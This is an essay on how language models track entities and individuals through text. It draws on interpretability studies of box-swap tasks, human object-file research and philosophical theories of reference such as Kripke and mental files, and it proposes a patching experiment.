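A tag on an object's word can't help with an instruction that doesn't mention any objects. Oh and Demberg (2026) used instructions of this kind in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*. In their task, Box R holds a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text then swaps the items in R and S without naming them, and the model is asked what R contains now.

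One possibility is that the model works out the whole new arrangement as soon as it reads the swap. The other, which Oh and Demberg call retrieval-conditioned rebinding, is that it leaves the rabbit and the sock where they were and uses the swap only when it needs an answer. If the boxes have order indices 0, 1 and 2, then swapping boxes i and j amounts to a rule for changing the index in the question:

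ρ(i) = j, ρ(j) = i, and ρ(k) = k for any other box

A question about Box R starts with index 0. The rule changes this to 1, and the model retrieves the sock, which the original description listed in that position.

Oh and Demberg's evidence favors rebinding. They moved the vector at the end of the swap sentence into a text with a different arrangement. This affected only the answer for the box that the original question was about, but it should have changed the answers for all three boxes if the vector held the whole new arrangement. Moving the vector from the point where the model gives its answer had a stronger effect, and it affected the answers for every box.

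They then searched for the attention heads responsible. In each model, a small group was enough to get most of the answers right with the other heads' outputs fixed at their averages. The baseline here is a random group of the same size:

| Model | Heads in the circuit | Whole model | Circuit alone | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 of 672 | 100% | 89% | 34% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83 of 768 | 100% | 91% | 38% |
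| Llama-3.2-3B | 42 of 672 | 71% | 71% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 99% | 84% | 38% |

One set of heads in the circuit seems to do the redirecting. Oh and Demberg copied those heads' attention patterns from a second text, where the right answer was an egg, listed first, into the text about the rabbit and the sock. In Gemma-2-9B this strongly raised the score of "rabbit", the first object in that text. When they changed the objects but not the order, the score of the new object barely changed, so the heads were passing on a position in the list rather than an object. In the Gemma models, the match between the index in the question and the index in the text was fairly clear, whereas in the Llama models most of the information was on the text's side.

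Tang and colleagues say that models gather facts in parallel, while Oh and Demberg describe a chain of steps. I think these accounts are compatible, and Oh and Demberg present theirs as agreeing with the earlier result.

In both cases, the objects stay where the text first put them, the model doesn't produce a new list for every box after any sentence, and it works out the answer after the question arrives. The difference is that a removal leaves a mark on a word for later use, while a swap leaves directions from one place in the list to another.

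Two swaps that both involve Box R are harder, because the model has to apply them in the right order. Oh and Demberg added a second swap only as a distraction, and they didn't test putting or removing.

Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, found that the vectors a model computes at an instruction contain more information than it normally uses. They had models read descriptions of boxes and then a swap sentence, and hid the descriptions before the models answered. The models could then look back only at the swap sentence, which names no objects, but whose vectors had been computed after the descriptions were read. Three ordinary models answered at most 6% of the questions correctly. Wu and Shomali then trained a small add-on that changed only how the model read those vectors, and accuracy rose to between 75% and 100%. Since the add-on didn't change the vectors,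 they must already have contained the information in some form.

The ordinary model mostly uses the vectors at the line that updates a variable to select which earlier line to read. In one experiment, a short program set a to 14, b to 18 and c to 20, then computed a = b + 1, which makes a equal 19. Wu and Shomali replaced the vectors at that last line with ones from a program that computed a = c + 1. Llama-3.1-8B then answered 21 in 64% of cases, and it stopped doing so when they hid the line that set c.

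Tang and colleagues' linear probes found no updated contents at the operations, but a better reader can recover some, so their result supports a slightly weaker conclusion. The reader may be doing part of the computation itself, as Wu and Shomali acknowledge. It also recovers contents only for the variables that the instruction mentions, which still isn't a running record of the whole scene.

Something similar happens in more ordinary conversation. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) studied eight models on dialogues in which a customer changes a request, for example by asking for a different day. Probes could read each value with about 90% accuracy at the point where the customer gave it. At the point where the model acts, a probe could barely distinguish the current value from the old one. Blocking the model's access to the old value reduced its support for that value even after the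 customer had replaced it, but less than half as much as when the value was still current. The model keeps both values and gives the outdated one less weight, which fails when that weight is still too high.

### Stories and human readers

Boxes are an unnatural thing to read about, and none of these studies measured how well people do. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, wrote short stories about someone tidying a room and gave them to 48 people as well as to models. A simplified example would be:

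> Nina put a key into the basket and saw a photo there. She moved the key to the box. Then she moved the photo to the bag. The key is in the

The easiest stories had one object in one place, and the hardest ones given to people had three objects and three places. People had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer, which left little time to take notes or treat the story as a puzzle.

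| Task for people | Easiest stories | Hardest stories |
|---|---|---|
| Name the place | 87.2% | 65.0% |
| Choose between two options | 89.0% | 76.0% |

These scores are, if anything, too high, because Drożdż and Heilbron left out anyone who scored below 50% on a task. Harder stories are also longer, but people's scores seemed to depend on how many things they had to keep track of, not on whether they had forgotten the earlier parts. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference once the researchers took complexity into account.

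Small models trained only to continue text are bad at answering questions, so Drożdż and Heilbron compared the probabilities the models assigned to two continuations. In one continuation of Nina's story, she later picks up the key from the box, and in the other, she picks it up from the basket. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, did little better than guessing, at 53.5%. The 410-million-parameter version reached the human level, and the 12-billion-parameter version scored 89.6%. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, were close to perfect at every level of difficulty, including a harder one that people didn't attempt.

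This is a much smaller model than the boxes task suggested was needed. Part of the difference comes from how the question is asked. Models not trained to answer questions did no better than chance when they had to name the place themselves. Versions of OLMo 2 further trained on instructions scored 55% at one billion parameters and 94% at 32 billion.

Drożdż and Heilbron tested whether the models were just guessing from what is typical, such as keys being in boxes. They replaced the objects with invented words such as "kel" and "bood", or with things that nobody keeps in a drawer, such as a volcano or justice. The change did affect the models, which assigned the stories with invented words probabilities at least 10¹⁷ times lower, but their accuracy stayed within three percentage points of what it had been.

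### How a model can do well without a running record

Drożdż and Heilbron point out that researchers can't tell from a model's answers alone how it arrives at them. They also ask the model where one object is, whereas in the boxes task it has to name everything in one place.

In the published example stories, the last sentence to move an object also names the place where it ends up. A model could therefore find the key's last move and copy the place from it, without tracking where the key had been before or where the photo was. This would work just as well for a "kel", so the invented words rule out guessing from typical locations but not this method. A model that gathers facts on demand should be good at it.

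Relatedly, the comparison with people is uneven because people had to answer from memory, whereas a transformer can look back at every word of the story after it sees the question. Kim and Schuster argued that a fair comparison on the boxes task would let people reread the text, and reported that they had no trouble with the task themselves when they could do so. The decline in human accuracy may show how hard it is to hold a whole scene in mind, which the models perhaps never do.

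Gathering facts can go a long way on the boxes task too. A box's contents are given by

contents = (objects first described there, put in or moved in) − (objects removed or moved out)

The order of the operations doesn't matter here, as long as no object returns to a box it has left. A model that applied this rule in parallel would get most of the task right without ever computing what was in the box partway through. It would fail when an object returned, and a model that ignored which box an object had left would fail on the two pills.

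A running record is more useful when one step depends on the result of another. In "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 5", for example, what moves depends on everything that has happened to Box 2. Kim and Schuster included such instructions in another version of their task, and GPT-3.5's performance again fell quickly towards the baseline as the number of operations grew.

Recent models still have trouble with this. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts problems into four levels, which are easiest to see as ways of changing a variable in a program, and tests models on sequences of up to 64,000 changes. It reports these results for a range of Gemini, Claude and GPT models:

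| Kind of change | Example | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Set once | x = 4, and never again | Do well |
| Replace with a new value | x = 4, later x = 2 | Do well |
| Change using the old value | x = x + 5 | Get much worse as the sequence grows |
| Copy or swap between variables | x = y | Get much worse, and fail almost completely on the hardest problems |

At the first two levels, the latest assignment to x contains the answer, and a model only has to find it. Nina's key belongs at the second level. At the third and fourth levels, the answer may not appear anywhere in the text, and the model has to carry a result from each step to the next. If models rely on looking things up, we would expect the drop between the second and third levels. The drop doesn't prove that they do, because transformers also face theoretical limits on how long a chain of dependent steps they can follow, whatever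 method they use.

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) gives a more everyday example, a guessing game in which the model answers "higher" or "lower" and has to keep track of the range its earlier answers still allow to stay consistent. The model can look up those answers, but it can't look up the range unless it has written it down. One way around this problem is to have the model write out the state after each step, so that it can look it up later. Tang and colleagues suggest that reasoning in writing helps with boxes partly because each step then covers a shorter stretch of text, so the model's signals fade less.

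By this standard, Mara's change of career is an easy test, because the story states both jobs outright. Her salary would be a better test if the story gave her starting pay at the hospital and then mentioned only raises and cuts.

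## Is tracking an individual stronger evidence than surviving paraphrase?

A model might answer every question about Mara correctly under each of her names, and it might produce nearly the same vector for a sentence however someone words it. Neither kind of constancy alone settles what a state is about, but they differ in what stays the same. A paraphrase changes a sentence's words and keeps its meaning, while a story that moves from "Mara Quill" to "Wren" to "the baker" changes the meaning too and keeps only the person.

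### The case for yes

A vector that survives paraphrase may therefore represent only what a sentence means. But meaning alone can't explain why a model retrieves "nurse" from both "the baker" and "the woman whose patients called her Wren", because the two phrases differ in meaning. The obvious explanation is that the model links both phrases to Mara.

Philosophers have a further reason to separate a person from descriptions of that person. In *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke attacks the view that a name refers to whoever fits the descriptions speakers associate with it. The only thing many people know about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man named Schmidt did the work and Gödel got hold of the manuscript. On the view Kripke attacks, these people have been talking about Schmidt all along. Kripke thinks they have been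 talking about Gödel and getting him wrong. He thinks "Gödel" would still refer to Gödel even if nobody had discovered incompleteness and the proof had miraculously appeared on a sheet of paper.

*The Mental Files Theory of Singular Thought* adds that people can think about a particular individual without knowing enough to describe that individual uniquely. If Patrick the wombat had a twin with the same name, a person might be unable to give a description that fitted only Patrick, but could still think about him rather than his twin.

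The same can happen in a story. Suppose the next chapter reveals that Mara never trained as a nurse, that Tom secretly does all the baking, and that she took the name "Mara Quill" from a gravestone. Readers were wrong about her training, her baking and her name, but their beliefs were still about her. If their representation had consisted only of these descriptions, it would have been about nobody, or perhaps about Tom, since he does the baking.

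A thought about an individual can survive the loss of every description, so we should expect a representation of Mara to survive a change from one description to another. But a representation could also survive every change of description without being about anyone. Most of the argument that tracking an individual isn't stronger evidence than surviving paraphrase depends on this possibility.

### Object files

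In vision, a record of an object can outlast descriptions of it. In 1992 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs illustrated this with the onlookers who shout, "It's a bird! It's a plane! It's Superman!" The onlookers change their minds twice about what they see, but "it" refers to the same thing each time. Kahneman and colleagues proposed that the visual system opens an "object file" for the thing and corrects the entries as the object approaches.

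Their main experiment, which Hollingworth and Franconeri (2009), in *Object correspondence across brief occlusion is established on the basis of both*, describe, went like this:

1. Two empty boxes appear on a screen.
2. A letter appears briefly in each box, for example B in one and S in the other.
3. The letters vanish, and the empty boxes move to new positions.
4. One letter appears in one of the boxes, and the viewer names it as fast as possible.

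People are usually faster if B reappears in the box that held it before. They saw B at the start in either case, so having seen it recently can't explain the difference. Location can't explain it either, because both final positions are equally far from where B first appeared. The visual system must have stored the letter with the box. In Mara's story, "nurse" is like the letter, and Mara is like the moving box.

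The boxes look alike, so only their movements show which is which. *Mental Files* (Murez and Recanati, 2016) describes a more extreme case, the tunnel effect. A yellow ball goes behind a screen, and a red cup comes out the other side at the right moment. Viewers can't help seeing one object that changed behind the screen. When ten-month-old infants see a red ball and a blue ball come out in turn from opposite sides of a screen, they expect only one object behind it, though other tests show that they notice the change of color.

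Kahneman and colleagues thought that only an object's position and movement decide which file it gets. Its color and shape would be stored in the file, and the visual system could read them only after finding the file by position and movement. They tested this by giving the letters different colors and making the boxes jump to new positions, so that movement gave no clue. People named a letter no faster when it kept its color.

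This result is an imperfect model for the case for yes, because descriptions may play some part in finding the file. Hollingworth and Franconeri thought the test was unfair to color. The old boxes had stayed on the screen for 87 milliseconds after the new ones appeared, which strongly suggested that the two sets were different boxes. The viewers could also have remembered the letters as words, separately from how they looked.

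In their own version, viewers saw two disks, each with an unfamiliar shape inside. The shapes vanished, and the disks moved behind a screen. The screen then disappeared to show the disks with shapes in them again, and viewers had to decide whether both shapes were the same as before.

| What could link the disks before and after | How much faster people were when the shapes were in the matching disks |
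|---|---|
| Their paths (both disks the same color) | 73 ms |
| Their colors (paths uninformative) | 32 ms |

Color therefore helped when movement gave no clue. In three further experiments, color also made a difference when movement did give a clue, even when the two conflicted.

This is still in dispute. *Surface features do not guide object continuity* reached the opposite conclusion with the same kind of task. But in *Perceptual Attribution and Perceptual Reference*, Quilty-Dunn and Green collect evidence from many other tasks in which surface features matter. In one study, the advantage for letters in the same box vanished if the boxes suddenly changed color while moving. Another study used a row of three objects that disappeared and came back a little farther to the right. Viewers saw either the whole row moving or the leftmost object hopping over the other two. They saw the whole row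 move 85% of the time when the objects' brightness favored that interpretation, and 22% of the time when it favored the hop. *The role of color in transsaccadic object correspondence* adds that drastic changes in an object's features can break its continuity across an eye movement.

Quilty-Dunn and Green conclude that the visual system relies on whichever features are informative at the time. For example, color is a good guide to whether a notebook is the one you left on the desk yesterday, but it's a bad way to recognize a particular chameleon, because chameleons change color.

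This makes the comparison with text closer. A reader has no path to follow and has to find Mara's file partly through descriptions, such as using "the baker" to identify whoever opened the bakery. Even vision doesn't ignore descriptions, so it would be unreasonable to require a model to do so. A fairer requirement is that other evidence can override them. If Mara has given up nursing and another nurse walks in, the model should no longer take "the nurse" to mean Mara, even if the description fitted her well at the start.

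A feature can also help to find an object without being the main thing stored about it. In *Probing the language of perception*, Caulfield, Halberda and Green (2026) showed people displays such as one red tilted bar among green tilted bars. The color makes the red bar stand out, and people preferred the description "That red bar is tilted" to "That tilted bar is red." In a related memory test, people were less precise about the feature that made an object stand out than about its other feature. Similarly, in "The baker hired Tom," "baker" identifies Mara and "hired Tom" adds new information about her.

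The visual evidence may not fully carry over to thought and language. In *Let's Get Rid of the Concept of an Object File*, Block (2023) argues that the term "object file" covers two fundamentally different things: object representations in perception, which are like pictures, and those in working memory and thought, which are conceptual and partly like language. Block also doubts that the first kind can ground thoughts about particular individuals. If Block is right, the experiments with boxes still show that a record can outlast its entries, but they are only an analogy for what a reader does, and a looser one for what a language model does.

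### The case for no

The mark "first person introduced" would also stay the same when Mara's descriptions change. If "Wren", "she" and "the baker" all got the mark from "Mara Quill", the model could use any of them to retrieve "nurse". The lookback experiments showed that models use such marks. The same mark works for a person, a box or a cup of coffee, so it doesn't seem to involve a link to Mara.

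This objection is right that the mark does not identify an individual, but the mark alone does not have to. Murez and Recanati distinguish three components of a mental file: the file itself, the relations that determine whom it is about, and the information in it. The number on a filing cabinet drawer does not identify the person whose papers are inside, but the papers can still be about someone. An order index could play the same role as the drawer number. Finding one leaves open what information the file contains and, more importantly here, which relations determine whom it is about.

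A chain of links between words is a more serious rival, because it needs no file at all:

"baker" → "bakery" → "She" → "her" → "Mara Quill" → "nurse"

Each step can rely on a simple association, such as linking a trade to its workplace or a pronoun to the last woman mentioned. The model would then answer correctly about the baker's first job, even though none of its vectors would represent Mara throughout the text. The experiments on pronouns suggest that models rely heavily on such associations.

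Chains aren't disreputable in themselves. On the theory of names associated with Kripke, people today can refer to Gödel because they got the name from others, who got it from others, and so on back to the man himself. The trouble with the model's chain is that it may end at the words "Mara Quill". (Whether anyone in the world lies beyond those words is a separate question.)

Quilty-Dunn and Green report that when people match the objects in the row of three, they use the objects' own properties rather than those of the retinal image. Visual tracking therefore starts from something like the constancies that Schulte requires. A text model may lack this advantage, because it may connect "baker" with "bakery" by comparing only the words.

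Success at tracking several individuals may not show that the tracker knows which one is which. *The Mental Files Theory of Singular Thought* describes a well-known task in which viewers see eight to twelve identical circles. A few flash to mark them as targets, and then all the circles move around for about ten seconds. People can still pick out about four targets at the end. But if the experimenter names each target at the start, they can hardly ever say which one was named Pat. The psychologist Brian Scholl compares this to keeping a finger on each of two objects and then having no idea which one your left finger was on at first.

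Scholl takes this as a reason to doubt that people track each target as an individual, since they might only track which circles belong to the group. One reply is that a name is just another entry in the file, and people are known to remember entries poorly while tracking. Either way, a question such as "Is the baker one of the people from the hospital?" would be a bad test of whether a model tracks individuals, because the model could answer it by tracking the group without knowing which member the baker was.

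### Neither test contains the other

Tracking an individual is the harder test, but passing it doesn't guarantee that a model will survive paraphrase. "Mara was a nurse and Tom was a plumber" means the same as "Tom was a plumber and Mara was a nurse", but the order index for Mara changes from first to second. A model that relied on this index could track her perfectly through each version and still fail a test of paraphrase invariance.

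The opposite failure, surviving paraphrase without tracking individuals, requires two people who are hard to tell apart. Suppose identical twins work as nurses on the same ward, and one leaves to open a bakery while the other stays. An encoder that turned this into "a nurse left, a nurse opened a bakery, a nurse stayed" would give the same output for any rewording, but its output wouldn't show whether the nurse who opened the bakery was the one who had left or the one who had stayed. It would also fail a paraphrase test that checked whether texts with different meanings get different outputs, but only if that test included twins. The two pills in the boxes task caused a similar confusion.

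The differences are easier to see for a single vector, the one at "the baker":

| What the vector holds | Tell the story with Tom first | Call her "Tom's employer" instead | Add a twin who also bakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara's place in the order | Changes | Stays the same | Different for the twin |
| The meaning of "the baker" | Stays the same | Changes | Same for the twin |
| A link to a file on Mara | May change, but still leads to Mara | Stays the same | Different for the twin |

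A model could use a different vector to refer to the same character each time it reads a story. Comparing vectors from two tellings would then suggest that the model had lost track of Mara, even if it could use both vectors to retrieve information about her. It is better to use activation patching to test what information the model retrieves with a vector than to check whether the vectors look the same.

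### How much stronger is the evidence?

A likelihood ratio gives "stronger evidence" an exact sense. It compares how probable a result would be if a hypothesis were true with how probable it would be if the hypothesis were false. Here the hypothesis is that the model represents the individual, and the result is that it passes a test:

likelihood ratio = P(pass | it represents the individual) / P(pass | it does not)

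A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence. The odds after the test are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio, so passing the test with the higher ratio is stronger evidence.

Nobody knows the real probabilities for any model, so the ones in this example are invented to show how the calculation works. Suppose that before any test there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that the model represents the individual.

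| | Paraphrase test | Tracking test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pass if it represents the individual | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Chance of a pass if it does not | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.5 | 4 |
| Probability after a pass | 27% | 50% |
| Probability after a failure | 6% | 6% |

Under these numbers, the paraphrase test has a higher chance of a false pass because a model can pass it by representing only the meaning of a sentence. The tracking test has a slightly lower chance of a true pass because a model could represent Mara and still lose track of her in a complicated passage. A pass on the tracking test is therefore much better evidence that the model represents her, but a failure on either test is equally strong evidence against it.

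Now let the chance that a model passes the tracking test *without* representing the individual be x. Tracking gives the stronger evidence only if

0.8 / x > 1.5, which means x < 0.53

Above 53% the ranking reverses. At 70%, the ratio for tracking is only 1.14, and a pass raises the probability from 20% to just 22%. A test this bad is easy to write. Almost any model will find "nurse" if it is the only job in the story besides "baker", and an order index is enough to pass if Mara always comes first.

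A stricter paraphrase test can also reverse the ranking. It would change the order of clauses and include sentences with the same words but different meanings, which a model has to tell apart. If only 15% of models without a representation of the individual passed it, and the other numbers stayed the same, its ratio would be 6. So it makes little sense to rank the two criteria without saying how hard the tests are. Tracking is potentially the stronger evidence, because it can rule out sentence meaning as the explanation, which no set of paraphrases can. How strong it is in a given experiment depends on how well the experiment blocks the order index and the chain of words.

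If a model passes both of the original tests, multiplying 1.5 by 4 gives a ratio of 6 and a probability of 60%. This is correct only if passing one test doesn't change the chance of passing the other, both for models that represent the individual and for those that don't. Among models that don't, those that pass one test may well fail the other. Suppose that most false passes on the tracking test come from an order index, which rewordings that reorder clauses would expose, so that only a tenth of the models that falsely pass the tracking test also pass the paraphrase test. Then 2% of models without a representation of the individual pass both. If 72% of models with one pass both (0.9 × 0.8), the ratio is 36 and the probability rises to 90%. This is a good reason to combine the tests, although passing one could also make passing the other more likely, for example if larger models were better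 at everything.

### An experiment that combines the tests

A good experiment would make each rival predict a different answer. Here are two tellings of a story with the same people in a different order and with different jobs:

| | First telling | Second telling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mara was a nurse. | Tom was a barber. |
| 2 | Tom was a plumber. | Ines was a teacher. |
| 3 | Ines was a pilot. | Mara was a farmer. |
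| 4 | Mara's friends called her Wren. | Mara's friends called her Wren. |
| 5 | Mara opened a bakery. | Ines opened a bakery. |
| 6 | The baker hired Tom. | The baker hired Tom. |
| Question | What was the first job of Tom's employer? | What was the first job of Tom's employer? |
| Right answer | nurse | teacher |

The question doesn't contain the word "baker", so the model has to use the sixth sentence to answer. A researcher would take the vector at "baker" from the first telling, put it in the same place in the second, and see what the model answers.

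| Answer in the second telling | What the vector seems to have carried |
|---|---|
| teacher | Only the description "the baker", or nothing that the model used |
| nurse | The job itself |
| barber | Mara's place in the order |
| farmer | Something that leads to Mara |

To shuffle the order, the researcher would write a second telling for each of the six orders in which three people can appear. Mara comes first again in two of the six, so "her place in the order" and "something that leads to Mara" predict the same answer. In the other four, the predictions differ, and the answer should follow Mara wherever she appears.

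"Farmer" could still come from matching the word "Mara". To rule this out, the second telling could replace its third and fourth sentences with "Wren was a farmer" and never use the name "Mara". The first telling says that *Mara* opened the bakery, so a vector that had copied only the nearest name would match nothing in the second telling.

The story could continue, "She moved the shop to the harbor. The woman who had moved it gave Tom a raise." A single patch at "baker" should change the answer when the question asks for the first job of Tom's employer, the woman who moved the shop, or the person who gave Tom a raise. It should not change the answers to questions that refer to Ines or Tom by name. If the effect stopped at the next pronoun, the vector would have carried something that helped with one sentence but didn't connect the later mentions.

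In another version, Mara opens the bakery, hires Tom, and then sells the business to Ines. The next sentence is "The baker gave Tom a raise." Now "the baker" refers to two different women in the same text. The vector from the first mention should lead to Mara and the vector from the second to Ines, although the words are identical.

A version based on Kripke's argument would go further. Tom secretly does all the baking, but the customers think Mara is the baker and keep calling her that. One of them says that the baker is afraid of horses, and the model is asked who is afraid of horses. Tom is in Schmidt's position, because he fits the description but the customer is talking about Mara. A model that looks for whoever bakes will wrongly pick Tom.

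None of this rules out the possibility that the model follows a chain of words that happens to lead to Mara. To test for this, the researcher could let the model read the whole first telling and then block the later words from attending to the fifth sentence, where Mara opens the bakery. The model can still find her job if the vector at "baker" already contains a link to Mara, but the missing link should stop it if it works its way back one link at a time when the question arrives. A chain that passes the same label forward at every mention would also survive the block, but it would differ little from a file.

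The student with separate files for Cicero and Tully needed to be told they were the same man before combining what was in them. Similarly, adding the sentence "The baker was Mara" to the first telling should help a model that has separate files for the baker and Mara, but make little difference to a model that has a single file. This check is rough, because a reminder can help any model that has trouble finding things in a text.

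Existing studies have done several of these things separately:

| Part of the experiment | Closest existing result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| New descriptions | Zhang and colleagues exchanged vectors for one individual that came from different facts, and their small model usually still answered correctly | A large model, and a person who exists only in the prompt |
| One description or name, two individuals | Sakata and colleagues found separate clusters for individuals with the same name | A description that passes from one person to another |
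| Shuffled order | Prakash and colleagues, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues, patched between texts with different orders | People with more than one name |
| One patch, many later names | None of the studies discussed so far | The whole test |

Given the results so far, "barber" is a likely answer with only three people, because order indices are strong at the beginning and end of a list. "Farmer" should sometimes appear in the basic version, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models also search by name. The version in which Mara is only "Wren" is much harder to predict and would be the most informative.

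Even there, "farmer" would have a simple explanation. The vector at "baker" might contain a short list of names, "Mara" and "Wren", and the model might search for either. That list would already be a kind of file with two entries. It is hard to see how this design could avoid such entries, because Mara is invented. If the second telling used none of her names, nothing would identify its farmer as the first telling's nurse. By contrast, a model could recognize Prince in both tellings from what it learned in training.

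## Could the tracked individual exist only in the text?

Models can track individuals that exist only in the text. Researchers usually invent the individuals in tracking experiments, such as Mara Quill, an ale-loving Ann and a rabbit in Box R, so that a model can't rely on what it learned about them in training. Models even track an object with an invented name, such as a "kel", through a story about as well as they track a key.

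This is a problem for anyone who hopes that tracking connects a model to things in the world. As with the true and invented reports of an eruption, a model would produce the same vectors for a short story about Mara and for a newspaper report, in exactly the same words, about a real Mara Quill. It would therefore pass or fail every tracking test on both. As a likelihood ratio,

P(pass | Mara is real) / P(pass | Mara is invented) = 1

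so a pass is no evidence that there is a woman for the vectors to be about. Harder tests wouldn't help, because no test of the model could tell the two texts apart.

The objection also applies to real people. If a model tracks Prince through an article with the same mechanisms it uses for Mara, and those mechanisms work without a real person, then Prince's existence seems to play no part in the tracking. A critic could conclude that language models only track characters in texts, some of whom share a name and life story with a real person.

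### A record of one individual, but of whom?

The objection is right that tracking alone can't ensure that the tracked individual exists outside the text. But it conflates whether a state functions as a record of one individual with what determines which individual, if any, the record is about.

Suppose the police keep a file on a burglar for years. They add each new break-in, compare the entries and draw conclusions about the burglar's habits. Then they discover that a dozen unrelated thieves were responsible. The officers used the file as a record of one person, but no such person existed. If there had been a single burglar, they could have used the file in the same way, but it would have been a record of that burglar because the information would have come from that burglar's break-ins.

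Tracking tests provide evidence about whether a model has such a file. The question of which individual the file is about is a version of the distality problem, and the main answers appeal to facts outside the model, for instance the history of a name or the reasons training preserved a state. These answers differ in how much they depend on the model tracking individuals at all.

### Names with a history

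Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that a word's history can connect it to a thing even if the speaker knows almost nothing about it. They imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student, Luke, who texts the same words to a friend.

The trail isn't about anybody. Luke's message is about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it falsely credits him with a result that Kurt Gödel proved. Luke got the idea from a one-sentence article, which is all he has read about Peano. He still refers to Peano because he picked up the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. As in Kripke's story of Gödel and Schmidt, the name doesn't refer to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs.

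A model that learned from the same article seems closer to Luke than to the ants. Critics argue that a model receives only strings of symbols, and that the form of a symbol doesn't determine what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these strings have histories, which can connect them to things whether or not the model has access to those histories. Luke, for example, is wrong about the history of his own word. They also imagine Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen for exchanging messages. If Izzy learned to write competently about Peano, most people would presumably accept that he was referring to Peano.

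On this account, "Prince" refers to a man and "Mara Quill" refers to nobody, even if nothing inside the model differs between them. The name "Prince" can be traced back through millions of texts to the man himself, while "Mara Quill" can be traced back only to somebody making up a name.

Evidence of tracking would hardly change that conclusion. Luke refers to Peano without tracking him through a text, and a model that repeatedly lost track of Prince would still produce a name with the right history. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to the community, and tracking might help to show that it does. They take models' fairly ordinary use of language as some evidence of membership, and ordinary use includes distinguishing one person from another.

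Tracking matters more for words that are not names. The phrase "the baker" has no history of use that ties it to one particular woman. If the newspaper report about the real Mara calls her "the baker", the model's vector at that word can get its connection to her from "Mara Quill" only if something in the model links the two. Tracking can pass a referent from one mention to the next, but it can't supply the referent of the first mention.

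Ostertag (2025) replies in *Language Models and Externalism* that history alone is not enough for reference. On Kripke's account, people who learn a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Ostertag calls the version without this requirement "naive externalism" and argues that it can't explain reference even in people.

Mandelkern and Linzen borrow a thought experiment in which another planet has a liquid, XYZ, that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. "Water" refers to H₂O here and to XYZ there, presumably because people here have always dealt with H₂O. But the word's history doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than *oxygen*. An explanation of why one thing happened rather than another has to cite a difference between them, and oxygen was present whenever water was. Ordinary speakers' deference to chemists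 doesn't explain it either, because what chemists count as water varies from one experiment to another.

Names of people have the same gap. Prince's left foot was present when his parents named him and at every concert he gave, so a causal chain runs from the name back to the foot as well as to the man.

Tracking could help a little here. A record that combines "founded a record label" with "had a sister named Tyka", and that stays in use when its subject takes a new name, is organized like a record of a person rather than of a foot. But Ostertag mainly doubts whether models intend to preserve a name's reference. Treating the second "Prince" in an article as the same individual as the first is weak evidence of that intention, because matching the words would give the same result. Ostertag accepts that models' words could in principle refer if models do have the intention, or if reference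 doesn't require it.

### Where the information came from

*Making AI Intelligible*, by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, starts from files instead of names. Its main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary system that processes a mass of data about a woman called Lucie and rates her as high risk. Her name may play almost no part in the calculation, so the output might mean only that *someone* with all the properties in her file is high risk. It would then be unclear whether the output applies to Lucie, since a few of the many entries are bound to be wrong about her.

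Cappelen and Dever avoid this result by treating the data as a mental file, which can be about Lucie even if its entries are wrong. Following the philosopher Gareth Evans, they suggest that a system can refer to the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training.

Evans's example is a young man, nicknamed Turnip, who leaves his village. Many years later a stranger settles there, and the older villagers think Turnip has come back. At first, most of what they associate with "Turnip" comes from the man who left, so the name still refers to him and they are mistaken about the stranger. As they see more of the stranger, the old information matters less, and eventually "Turnip" refers to the stranger.

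Some facts matter more than others to dominance, so it can't be settled by counting them. Cappelen and Dever think dominance also depends on what a system's interpreters want to know. Suppose a system that assesses the American economy gradually comes to rely on data from California. Whether its reports are then about California or the whole country may depend on whether its users care more about precision or generality.

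On this view, evidence of tracking can change which individual we should say a state is about. We can't identify a file's dominant source until we know what is in the file. Suppose a model has read letters about both Turnips. If it pools everything in one file, the file is about whichever man is the source of the information that matters most. If it keeps the two men apart, it has a file on each. The letters and their histories are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from how the model groups what it has read.

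But grouping can't create a source. Most of the information in Mara's file comes from the writer, but the story isn't about the writer. If the writer based Mara on an aunt, nearly everything in the file might come from the aunt, but Mara would still be fictional. The account needs a way to distinguish the subject of a text from the inspiration for a character, and causal dominance doesn't seem to provide one.

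### What training selected

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply theories of biological function to language models. They are interested in referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing in the world that it represents. A state of a model has it if two conditions hold:

1. The state carries information about the thing, through a causal connection that may be long and indirect.
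2. A history of selection, such as evolution or training, has given the state the function of carrying that information.

They think models can meet the first condition easily. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it, and text connects a model to the world in a similar way. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, sees a significant difficulty here, because people often use words when the things they refer to are absent, as when they discuss the past, say something false or tell a story. In any case, Mara's file can't carry information about Mara, because she doesn't exist.

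The second condition is harder to meet. When a model learns to predict the next token, its success depends only on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that next-token prediction is only the model's proximate function, and that training may also select for functions that involve the world. Their clearest case is the additional training that chatbots receive. If human judges compare pairs of answers and prefer the more accurate one, training strengthens the internal states that led to it, and those states persist because they carry information about the world.

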